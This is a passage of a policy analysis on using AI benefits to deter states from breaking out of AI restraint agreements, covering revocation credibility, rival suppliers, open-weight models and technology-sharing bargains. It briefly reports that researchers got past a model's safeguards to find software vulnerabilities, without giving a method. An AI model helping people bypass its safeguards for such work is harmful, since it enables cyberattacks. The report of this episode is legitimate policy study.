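Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could make m large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what other states think. Patell and Guest see more potential in assets that the leader would forfeit, such as AI chips deposited in another country, as described earlier. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a dominant United States might retake them by force, though to succeed it would have to strike its adversary and the host country at the same time.

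They conclude that reassurance is very difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will become dominant and wants to exploit its dominance, but more feasible if rivals are uncertain about either. A promise to continue benefits is easier to secure, because a provider gains much less by breaking it than by exploiting dominance. If stopping payments saves the provider 10 a year, worth 100 in present value, a forfeitable deposit slightly above 100 removes the incentive to stop. The deposit would have to grow if the provider's lead in AI later made the recipient's restraint less valuable to the provider.

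### Ways to make revocation more likely

Governments can write the response to a violation into law in advance. Miller found that American sanctions began to deter new nuclear programmes once Congress had legislated for them, which suggests that this can work. But laws usually contain exceptions. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its uranium enrichment, then wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Congress allowed a waiver in 1981, and large-scale aid resumed. The United States cut it again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Cooperation on Afghanistan had raised K and so lowered ρ. Removing the waiver would have made the threat more credible, but the United States would have lost Pakistan's help during the war.

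Another method is to make revocation happen unless someone stops it. Patell and Guest give the example of the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran deal. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments, and sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that resolution, Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. UN sanctions did return this way in September 2025. Patell and Guest are unsure whether there should be a way to halt automatic penalties in an emergency. A powerful violator might use it to escape punishment, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous.

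Coalitions can also raise or lower ρ through their voting rules. Suppose three providers vote independently. Each has an 80% chance of voting to revoke after a violation and a 5% chance of doing so when the recipient has complied. With the same G, δ and lag as before, the results are:

| Rule for ending the benefits | Chance for a violator | Chance for a compliant recipient | Smallest b that deters |
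|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | Less than 0.1% | 21.7 |
| Two of the three must agree | 90% | 0.7% | 12.5 |
| Any one can end them | 99% | 14% | 13.1 |

The consensus rule in the MIRI draft treaty resembles the first row. It protects compliant members very well but also protects violators. Majority voting does best here, although real governments often vote with their allies, which makes extra votes less informative. A major power may also refuse to join a coalition that can outvote it.

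A provider with many recipients has a reputation to protect, which raises W. To protect it, the provider has to punish violations by friendly states as well as hostile ones, since an exception for one shows the others that they might get one too. It must also take care not to cut off compliant recipients unfairly, because the other recipients would see that too.

Technical controls make revocation quick but do not by themselves make the provider willing to revoke. They help most when access expires unless the provider renews it, because a hesitant government then ends the benefit by doing nothing. However, this raises φ, because a missed deadline or a paperwork dispute could shut down a compliant country's hospitals. A recipient that fears this may spend heavily on its own systems.

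### South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure on South Korea in 1975 shows how these considerations work together. According to Drezner, the United States threatened to withhold loans and military aid and hinted that the alliance itself was at stake. South Korea then cancelled its plant for extracting plutonium.

The alliance was worth far more to South Korea than the loans, but the threat to end it was less credible. The United States had tens of thousands of troops there to deter a North Korean attack, and abandoning South Korea would have given it a stronger reason to build a bomb. Threatening to withdraw a smaller benefit can put more at risk if the threat is more credible. With a one-year lag and δ at 0.9, an alliance worth 30 a year puts 54 at risk if ρ is 0.2, while loans and nuclear supplies worth 8 a year put 65 at risk if ρ is 0.9.

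Taiwan also depended on the United States, which supplied reactors and enriched fuel for its nuclear power stations. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up extracting plutonium, but its nuclear institute resumed secret work in the 1980s. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then pressed Taiwan to shut down its research reactor, which it did that year.

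Washington did not have to carry out its main threats in either country, so the cases are better evidence that the two governments took the threats seriously than of what Washington would have done. This fits Miller's explanation of the Taiwanese case.

The United States was less consistent about rewarding compliance. In 1977, a year after South Korea cancelled the plant, President Carter announced plans to withdraw American ground troops from the country, and he suspended those plans only in 1979. Taiwan fared worse, because the United States switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later, for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's nuclear work. This may have made a bomb look more useful to Taiwan, although China's military threat was already a strong motive.

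Reardon finds that threats and inducements both worked on South Korea, but argues that inducements are more likely to secure lasting cooperation from allies. Volpe concludes from American bargaining with Japan in the 1960s that the United States should be willing to offer an ally enough to give up its nuclear ambitions, and then keep protecting it as promised.

### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

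Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

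The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. A former White House official compared the result to a cyber weapon, while Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable returned the next day.

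In this episode, a government tried to cut off access to a model that runs on a company's computers, and the cut-off itself took only hours. The episode does not test revocation as a punishment, because no foreign state had broken a promise. In the earlier example of an 18-month lag, ending the contracts took one month, so even an instant shut-off would have left 17 months of detecting, attributing and deciding.

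The order was expensive because it was not selective. If a provider can stop one country's access only by stopping everyone's, K includes the lost business from every customer, and a threat against a single violator becomes much less credible. More selective methods exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the government first restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations. A provider could likewise give each recipient state separate accounts and close one state's without affecting the others.

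The wider harms are harder to measure. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell abroad. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the reversal showed how hard the ban was to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The new filter and Anthropic's promises to cooperate more closely with the government may also explain the reversal.

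For a state that might accept restraint in return for model access, the most worrying part of this episode is that foreign users lost access through no fault of their own. The direct loss was modest, since a 19-day interruption removes about 5% of a year's benefit if the recipient values every day equally. The greater harm is that a recipient may now see a larger chance of losing access even while it complies. Ten days before the letter, a presidential order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement between the company and the administration a "fragile truce".

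The episode also seems to have influenced another company, much as revoking one recipient's benefits is supposed to influence the others. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to all future frontier models. But OpenAI is an American company subject to American law, and a foreign government would have more freedom to refuse.

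A threat also deters best when its target knows what would trigger it. In August, the government finished a framework for releasing advanced models but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A state offered access to American models would therefore have had no published rule showing what could end that access or whether the offer was permitted.

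## Competing providers and open-weight models

A provider can revoke benefits exactly as it promised and still fail to deter breakout, because the recipient may find another supplier. The *outside option*, written a, is the value per year of what the recipient could get elsewhere after revocation. Losing the provider then costs the recipient only b − a a year, and the incentive constraint becomes

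b ≥ a + G(1 − δ)/δᴸ.

With G at 100, a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a detection lag L of one year, the smallest benefit that deters breakout is 11.1 if there is no other supplier. An outside option worth 5 raises it to 16.1, and one worth 10 raises it to 21.1.

The outside option adds the same amount to the requirement at any discount factor. In a fragile treaty with δ at 0.7, an outside option of 5 raises the requirement from 42.9 to 47.9, or 12%, compared with 45% when δ is 0.9. Rival suppliers are therefore a proportionally bigger problem for a treaty that is otherwise working well.

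The formula applies only when the rival's supply would replace the provider's. If the recipient can use both at once, as when a country gets chips from one power and protection from another, it has the rival's supply whether or not it complies. In that case a drops out of the formula, and the recipient risks losing all of b if it stops complying. The formula does apply to two similar AI models, because the second adds little while the recipient has the first but can replace it if it is withdrawn.

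Finding a replacement can also take time. If the recipient needs two years after the cut-off to arrange a substitute worth 15 a year, the required benefit falls from 26.1 to 23.3. But a recipient that breaks out in secret can use the detection lag to find its next supplier.

### Third states that replace lost trade

Sanctions provide the best evidence on replacement suppliers. Early's *Busted Sanctions* analysed 96 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002, about two thirds of which failed. Sanctions were much less likely to succeed if even one outside country traded extensively with the target. Extra foreign aid to the target separately reduced the chance of success, while a sudden fall in aid increased it.

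Most of this trade is for profit. Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for lira in 2012 and used the money to buy gold, which was not then under international sanctions. Between July and August, Turkey's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million to $1.9 billion. Couriers carried much of the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, and traders there could ship it on to Iran.

The Emirates had been a military ally of the United States since 1994. Early finds that American allies are much more likely than other countries to trade extensively with sanctioned states, partly because the alliance protects them from retaliation. A coalition of AI providers therefore can't assume that its own members will refuse to supply a violator.

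Replacing lost benefits with aid is rarer because the supplier has to pay for it. Early's main example is Cuba, which received aid from the Soviet Union, later from Venezuela, and from China both during and after the Cold War. All three countries had political reasons to defeat American sanctions.

The new supplier's motives affect the size of a. A profit-seeking supplier charges a desperate customer more, so if a service is worth 20 a year and the new supplier charges 12, the outside option is worth only 8. A supplier with political motives may charge nothing, which raises the outside option to 20.

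Early's results may overstate the effect, since traders and patrons could prefer targets that already look able to hold out. Early and Spice (2011) found in *Unmasking the Black Knights* that the effect of outside help depends on its timing, scale and motive. A provider therefore needs to estimate whether a rival exists, how much it would supply and how soon.

### How competition weakens the condition

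Suppose a provider sells the recipient an AI service that is worth 20 a year to the recipient and costs 4 a year to supply. The benefit b is then 20 minus the price. A rival offers the same service with no conditions attached:

| Rival's price | Outside option a | Smallest b that deters | Highest price the provider can charge | Provider's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
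| 10 | 10 | 21.1 | −1.1 | −5.1 |
| 4, the cost of supply | 16 | 27.1 | −7.1 | −11.1 |
| Free | 20 | 31.1 | −11.1 | −15.1 |

A negative price means the provider pays the recipient to use the service. Without a rival, the provider can deter breakout and still make a profit. Once the rival sells at cost, the service contributes nothing to deterrence, and the provider must cover the full 11.1 itself.

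Instead of paying more, the provider could stop demanding restraint. Suppose the recipient's business yields a profit of 10 a year, which two providers share equally if they offer the same terms. Each also values the recipient's restraint at R a year. If either drops the condition, it wins all the business and the recipient breaks out. One provider's yearly payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps the condition | Rival drops it |
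|---|---|---|
| **Provider keeps the condition** | 5 + R | 0 |
| **Provider drops it** | 10 | 5 |

If R is 3, the providers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each drops the condition and gets 5, although each would get 8 if both kept it. If R is 8, each prefers to keep the condition if it is at least 62.5% confident that the other will too. Repetition helps here as well. With R at 3, the threat of permanent competition is enough to preserve the condition if δ is at least 0.4 and each provider can see the other's terms. Secret side deals would make the condition harder to preserve.

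The early market for nuclear technology followed this pattern. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Competing sellers cut prices, offered better equipment and relaxed the rules on its use, since a seller known for strict rules could lose the contract. Buyers could get these concessions without starting a bidding war, because even a seller negotiating alone with a buyer knew that other sellers were waiting.

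The United States and the Soviet Union began working together in 1975 to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel that restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium technology. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and two between 1975 and 1990. After that, North Korea built a bomb and South Africa disarmed, which left the total unchanged.

The fall is smaller after adjusting for the length of each period. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years before 1975 and every eight years from then until 1990. Gheorghe's explanation also competes with Miller's, because Congress made the threat of nuclear sanctions credible in the same decade. The two may have reinforced each other, since sanctions deter less if the target can still buy what it needs.

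### A joint offer

Rival providers can restore their leverage by agreeing that neither will supply a violator. If the rival in the example above sells at cost, the provider loses 11.1 a year by deterring breakout. With an agreement, *a* falls to 0, and the provider can again deter breakout and make a profit of up to 4.9. The two providers can share the difference of 16.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the superpowers made such an arrangement over nuclear weapons. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds after newly armed allies became harder to manage, as France did for the United States within NATO and China did for the Soviet Union. They then cooperated to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either from gaining at the other's expense.

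Coe and Vaynman's model combines two common explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it was a bargain most states accepted willingly and that it was a cartel the superpowers imposed. In the model, the superpowers must coerce the few states that would build weapons anyway, but they can do so only because most states comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in records of how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply, and conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation.

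The same reasoning applies to the cost of inducements. If 30 states could break out and each needed 11.1 a year, the providers would have to supply 333 a year. If 27 of them preferred a world of mutual restraint and trusted the providers to stop the other three, about 33 a year would be enough, as long as none of the 27 pretended to need payment.

Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which gave both sides a reason to stabilise Europe. Moscow worried most about a West German bomb. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. On this account, the joint policy held only where neither superpower had a more pressing interest.

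Unequal commitment is a serious weakness in a joint offer. Suppose each of two providers has an 80% chance of cutting off a violator, and the recipient can get everything it needs from either one. The recipient loses its benefits only if both cut it off, which has a 64% chance if they decide independently. The required benefit is then 17.4, compared with 13.9 for a single, equally reliable provider. Each provider therefore has to monitor the other's deliveries as well as the recipient's restraint.

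Macdonald notes in the same forum that it is an open question whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding even the nuclear arrangements. But the superpowers Coe and Vaynman describe were also bitter rivals, and they cooperated once each had seen what the spread of nuclear weapons did to its own alliances. The United States and China have not yet had a comparable experience with AI.

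### The rival offers of 2026

China and the United States were building separate networks of AI partners in 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

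The training offer is small. Even if all the places went to the other 28 founding members, each country would get about 36 a year. Cheap or free Chinese models could matter more. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasts China's offer of such models with the G7 summit that ended in France on 17 June, where leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Anthropic's two newest models had been cut off five days before the summit ended, which probably made the American offer look less dependable.

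Neither side's offer is yet conditional on AI restraint. China presents its help as support for development. The G7's access for trusted partners would depend on a country's relations with the United States, so a country could qualify while building frontier AI, or fail to qualify despite having no AI programme. To use the offer for deterrence, the G7 would have to make restraint one of the criteria for trusted-partner status.

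The American approach also includes a November 2026 agreement with eight partners to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. Such an accord could worsen a violator's outside option for goods that only these nine governments control, but it does not limit what China itself can supply.

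A country that both sides want as a partner can benefit from this rivalry. Suppose Chinese services are worth 10 a year to it and come without a demand for restraint. The country might happily sign an agreement to get an American offer worth 15. But revocation would take away only 5 a year, because the country could switch to the Chinese services. With a one-year lag, that puts 45 at risk, less than half of what is needed to deter a breakout worth 100.

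### Models that nobody can take back

A rival provider can later decide to join a cut-off, but nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are openly released. An open-weight model therefore sets a minimum for the outside option of every state that can run it.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models. What this lag is worth depends on how quickly a model loses value as newer ones appear. Suppose access to the best closed model is worth 20 a year, and a model loses half its value for each year that it is behind:

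| Lag of the best open-weight model | Its yearly value | Yearly loss from revocation | Present value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29 |
| 6 months | 14.1 | 5.9 | 53 |
| 12 months | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 24 months | 5 | 15 | 135 |

Access to the closed model deters a breakout worth 100 only if the lag is at least 14 months. A shorter lag is enough for uses in which even a slightly older model is much less useful, such as defending networks against the newest AI-assisted attacks. If a model loses half its value every three months, a six-month lag puts 135 at risk.

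American companies' choices suggest that models some months behind the leading ones are acceptable for much commercial work. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees describes startups and large companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. These companies could have bought access to the leading American models instead. A government may care more than a company about having the newest capabilities, but also about having a model that no foreign power can switch off.

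The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend building up American open models, which might reduce dependence on Chinese developers. But a better American open model would improve every recipient's outside option just as a Chinese one does.

A treaty could make the problem worse. If it stops the best closed models from improving while open models catch up to them, privileged access loses its value. The treaty would then have to restrict open releases as well, or the provider would have to offer something else.

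Open-weight models leave several other benefits intact:

| Benefit | Does an open-weight model replace it? | Who else might supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No | Very few manufacturers |
| Rented computing power | No | Cloud companies in states outside the coalition |
| The newest capabilities | Not until open models catch up | Rival developers of closed models |
| Money | No | Any rich state |
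| Security guarantee | No | Another major power, though rarely at short notice |

Computing power is especially useful as leverage because an open-weight model needs it to run. Suppose that, with open-weight models six months behind, a recipient that loses only access to the closed model keeps 14.1 of its original benefit of 20 a year, but only 4 if it also loses most of its rented computing power. Revocation then takes away 16 a year instead of 5.9, which is enough to deter the breakout.

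### Whether everyone has to join

The more a provider relies on chips and computing power, the more it matters who controls them. The technical governance team at MIRI argues that a coalition can enforce a halt to the development of superintelligence without including every country, because the AI chip supply chain is narrow. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

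A state cut off from this supply keeps the chips it already has, but they wear out and become obsolete. Suppose they are worth 10 in the first year after revocation and lose half their value every four years. This is equivalent to a constant outside option of about 4, and the required benefit is 15.2. If a state outside the coalition sold replacements that kept the value at 10, the required benefit would be 21.1.

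MIRI's team also describes how non-members weaken a coalition. They are expensive to monitor, and members could secretly move forbidden research there. A few emigrating researchers could greatly strengthen a foreign programme. Work outside the coalition on chips and algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, although MIRI expects a state with few chips to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Companies that escape the rules could undercut those that follow them, giving companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining. MIRI therefore recommends both rewarding members and penalising non-members, for instance by banning imports of non-members' AI services.

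The opposing argument is that leverage does not last once buyers have alternatives. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, applies this to American trade policy. From 2017 to 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept growing as companies shifted sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. The essay argues that AI still has few enough developers for governments to coordinate, but that this is changing as Chinese labs sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

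Tariffs are an imperfect comparison, because a company can replace a furniture factory much more easily than it can replace ASML. The case for a lasting chip monopoly is therefore stronger than the trade figures suggest, but the case for lasting control over access to models is weak. Gheorghe's history supports some caution about both. Some nuclear suppliers stayed outside the cartel because they could profit from selling on easier terms, and a shortage of AI chips would similarly reward any new manufacturer.

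Much of the disagreement depends on whether China is in the coalition. MIRI's claim that outsiders could hardly produce advanced chips assumes that China is a member. If China stays out, it can offer other countries its own models and whatever chips it can spare, so the coalition's leverage over them shrinks to the margin by which its supply is better than China's. If China joins, the United States and China together could leave a smaller state with almost no alternative. They would have much less leverage over each other, because each could fall back on its own AI industry if the other cut it off.

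## Benefits that help the recipient break out

Computing power is valuable to a recipient partly because it can be used to train AI models, which also makes it useful for breakout. Many AI benefits raise both the yearly benefit b and the breakout gain G, which the calculations so far have treated as independent. Some also shorten the time a breakout takes.

### Testing a benefit for the capacity it adds

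Suppose a transfer raises the recipient's yearly benefit by Δb and its breakout gain by ΔG. It strengthens deterrence only if

Δb × δᴸ/(1 − δ) > ΔG.

The left side is the extra value the recipient would lose if its benefits were revoked. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a detection lag L of one year, each extra unit of value per year puts another 9 units at risk.

Let G be 100, and suppose the provider already supplies a benefit of 10 a year. That puts 90 at risk, slightly too little to deter breakout. The provider could add one of three services:

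| Addition | Extra yearly benefit | Extra breakout gain | Total at risk | Total breakout gain | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI service | 3 | 0 | 117 | 100 | Yes |
| Access to a general AI model | 6 | 30 | 144 | 130 | Yes |
| Rented computing power | 8 | 90 | 162 | 190 | No |

The recipient would most like the computing power, but it weakens deterrence, increasing the shortfall from 10 to 28. In a fragile treaty with δ at 0.7, each extra 1 a year in benefits adds only 2.3 to the value at risk. Model access would then weaken deterrence too, because it would add 14 to the value at risk but 30 to the breakout gain.

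ΔG depends partly on how long the recipient can use the help. If a secret project takes three years and the provider discovers it after one year and ends the rental, the recipient has to finish the project some other way. Chips and engineering knowledge, by contrast, stay useful until the project is finished.

A transfer can also raise G by shortening the project, even if it doesn't make the forbidden capability more valuable. Suppose the capability is worth 200 on completion, and inspectors have a 25% chance each year of finding the project in time to stop it. A three-year project has a 42% chance of success, so G is about 62 before costs. If the provider's help cuts the project to one year, the chance of success rises to 75% and G rises to 135.

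Gan measures this danger as catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop and still remain ahead. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. Its research speeds up as its capability grows, so early help has a larger effect than the transfer alone.

### A bargain in which the leader shares technology

The draft paper by Stafford and Trager, which they marked as preliminary in July 2022, studies a bargain whose inducement is technology itself. Two states, a leader and a laggard, compete over an indefinite number of periods. In each period:

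- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
- Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
- Any discovery that goes beyond what both states know may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains, and the loser pays, in every later period.
- If the race continues, the state that is ahead can share some or all of its extra knowledge.

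Ordinary discoveries have value of their own. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the full value each period, and if both have it, each gets half. A shared discovery brings the laggard no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the two states race permanently, which is the grim trigger again. The bargain restrains only the laggard, so this is not a model of a mutual halt. The leader keeps working towards transformative AI and will get there first.

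In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and a discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period in total. Winning the race is worth 1 a period and losing costs 4. Each state's research causes both states an average of 0.25 a period in accident damage, and δ is 0.95. With these values, the model gives the following gains from cooperating instead of racing:

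| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Gain to the leader | Gain to the laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | Race |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Cooperation |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | Race |

The leader's figures apply just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share it. Withholding one discovery lets the leader keep 0.45 a period indefinitely, which is worth 9. If the leader is three discoveries ahead, the race that follows reduces its payoff by only about 8.5, because it would probably win, so it withholds. If it is two ahead, the race reduces its payoff by 9.8, so it shares. A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up.

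Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It depends on high stakes. If losing the race reduced a player's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would cooperate even when one discovery behind, but the leader would not share at any gap, because it would fear a race too little. Raising the stakes therefore makes this cooperation possible, but also makes the race worse if cooperation fails.

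Under different conditions, a race becomes avoidable once the laggard is far enough behind, which Stafford and Trager call the *Hopeless Laggard effect*. If an ordinary discovery in the example were worth less than about 0.33 a period, a laggard with no hope of winning would stop its research without any deal. If accidents caused at least 0.45 in average damage, the leader would keep sharing at any large gap to prevent the laggard's accidents. Neither condition holds in the example, so a laggard that is far behind keeps researching for the ordinary discoveries. If those discoveries are valuable enough, no gap can prevent a race.

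### Cash compared with technology

If the leader paid the laggard in cash instead, the laggard would learn nothing while the leader continued to advance, so the gap would grow.

Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was six discoveries behind. The leader would have no reason to pay it after that, which is the same commitment problem that arises when Spaniel's recipient expects to lose its ability to build. When the laggard is five behind, it knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments. If the leader has an 80% chance of a discovery each period, the laggard can expect only 1.25 more periods of payment, so it may prefer to race immediately. A leader that expects this stops paying at a gap of five. The same problem then arises at a gap of four, and so on at smaller gaps, until the deal fails.

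If the chance of discovery were 5% per period, the last stage would take 20 periods on average, and the laggard might accept the payments. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off, offering technology works in cases where offering cash does not.

Sharing technology works in that model because the laggard keeps pace, so at every date the leader faces a rival that could start racing again if the sharing stopped. The capacity that makes it easier for the recipient to break out therefore also protects it from a provider that might abandon the deal.

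Cash works better in other cases. At a gap of three in the earlier example, sharing a whole discovery hurts the leader more than a race would, but a payment of 3 a period would satisfy both sides. Without a deal, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was, and that research would reduce the leader's payoff by about 3.7 a period, so the leader would always have a reason to pay. Cash also makes a deal more robust to surprises, because a growing gap makes an unexpected event less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race. In some cases both methods work, and in others the leader pays for a time and then stops, even though a race follows.

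Stafford and Trager also mention, but do not model, letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works. Access to a model on the provider's computers would be one way to do this. It would probably work more like cash than like shared knowledge, because the recipient's own ability to develop AI would fall behind. The benefits that do best on the capacity test may therefore leave a recipient least able to respond if the provider stops supplying them.

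### When each side can hide its work

In this model, the laggard is tempted to do secret research (discussed earlier as a case of tolerated cheating) because it still receives the leader's discoveries and falls no further behind if the research produces nothing.

Stafford and Trager also examine the opposite problem, in which the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The two states then agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. Suppose the interval is three periods, and the leader starts two discoveries ahead with a 40% chance of making another each period. If the leader discovers nothing for nine periods (a 1% chance), it has nothing left to share on the third date. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so a race begins, just as a false alarm can end a bargain between honest states.

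This bargain can still last a long time. Their calculations suggest that it is an equilibrium if ordinary discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

### Sharing too much, or sharing everything

The technology bargain works only while sharing leaves the gap unchanged. In the example, one extra discovery for the laggard would reduce the gap from two to one, and the laggard would then lose 4.1 by cooperating instead of gaining 2.2. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI benefit sharing carries the same risk, since a transfer that narrows the gap could lead a state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

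A smaller gap may also make a race less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before learning to control its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard takes this risk only if it catches up with the leader. In a highly hostile rivalry, a capable laggard may take it while still behind.

Yet complete sharing could have the opposite effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing a risk of catastrophe. In its main illustration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every laboratory published its findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace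 without such a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added.

Publishing everything would thus remove the head start from G. But the result holds only if everyone publishes immediately. A state that read its rivals' work while hiding its own would keep its head start. States outside the agreement could also use the published work.

Hidden progress is also a problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies restraint without transfers. Two firms improve their technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leader gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard races to catch up, the leader eventually pauses, and the firms advance only as fast as safety does when they are equal.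 Helping the laggard might then bring joint restraint sooner, although the paper does not model this. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, a longer delay before deployment lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

### Evidence from nuclear assistance

Nuclear assistance provides the longest record of transfers that could serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The most direct help is what *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) calls sensitive nuclear assistance. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Kroenig's later work defines this as help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material and facilities to produce it.

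Kroenig studied nuclear proliferation from 1945 to 2000, using case studies and a statistical analysis that controlled for other causes. States that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the nine states that acquired them in that period, Israel, China and Pakistan had received this assistance.

In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, supplied a weapon design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped to equip was running. Iraq, by contrast, spent ten years and many billions of dollars trying several enrichment methods without success. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, but neither gave it, and Egypt never built a weapon.

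But Kroenig's earlier research found that states were more likely to give sensitive help to a country that shared an enemy with them, and such a country may have been more determined to get a bomb even before it received help. France also did not give Israel this help in return for nuclear restraint, so the cases show how much capacity a transfer can add but do not test a conditional benefit.

Civilian nuclear help is closer to what an AI provider would offer. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states that received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced new security threats. It also found that states that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to start one. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown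 and Kaplow 2014) found a similar link between technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and weapons programmes.

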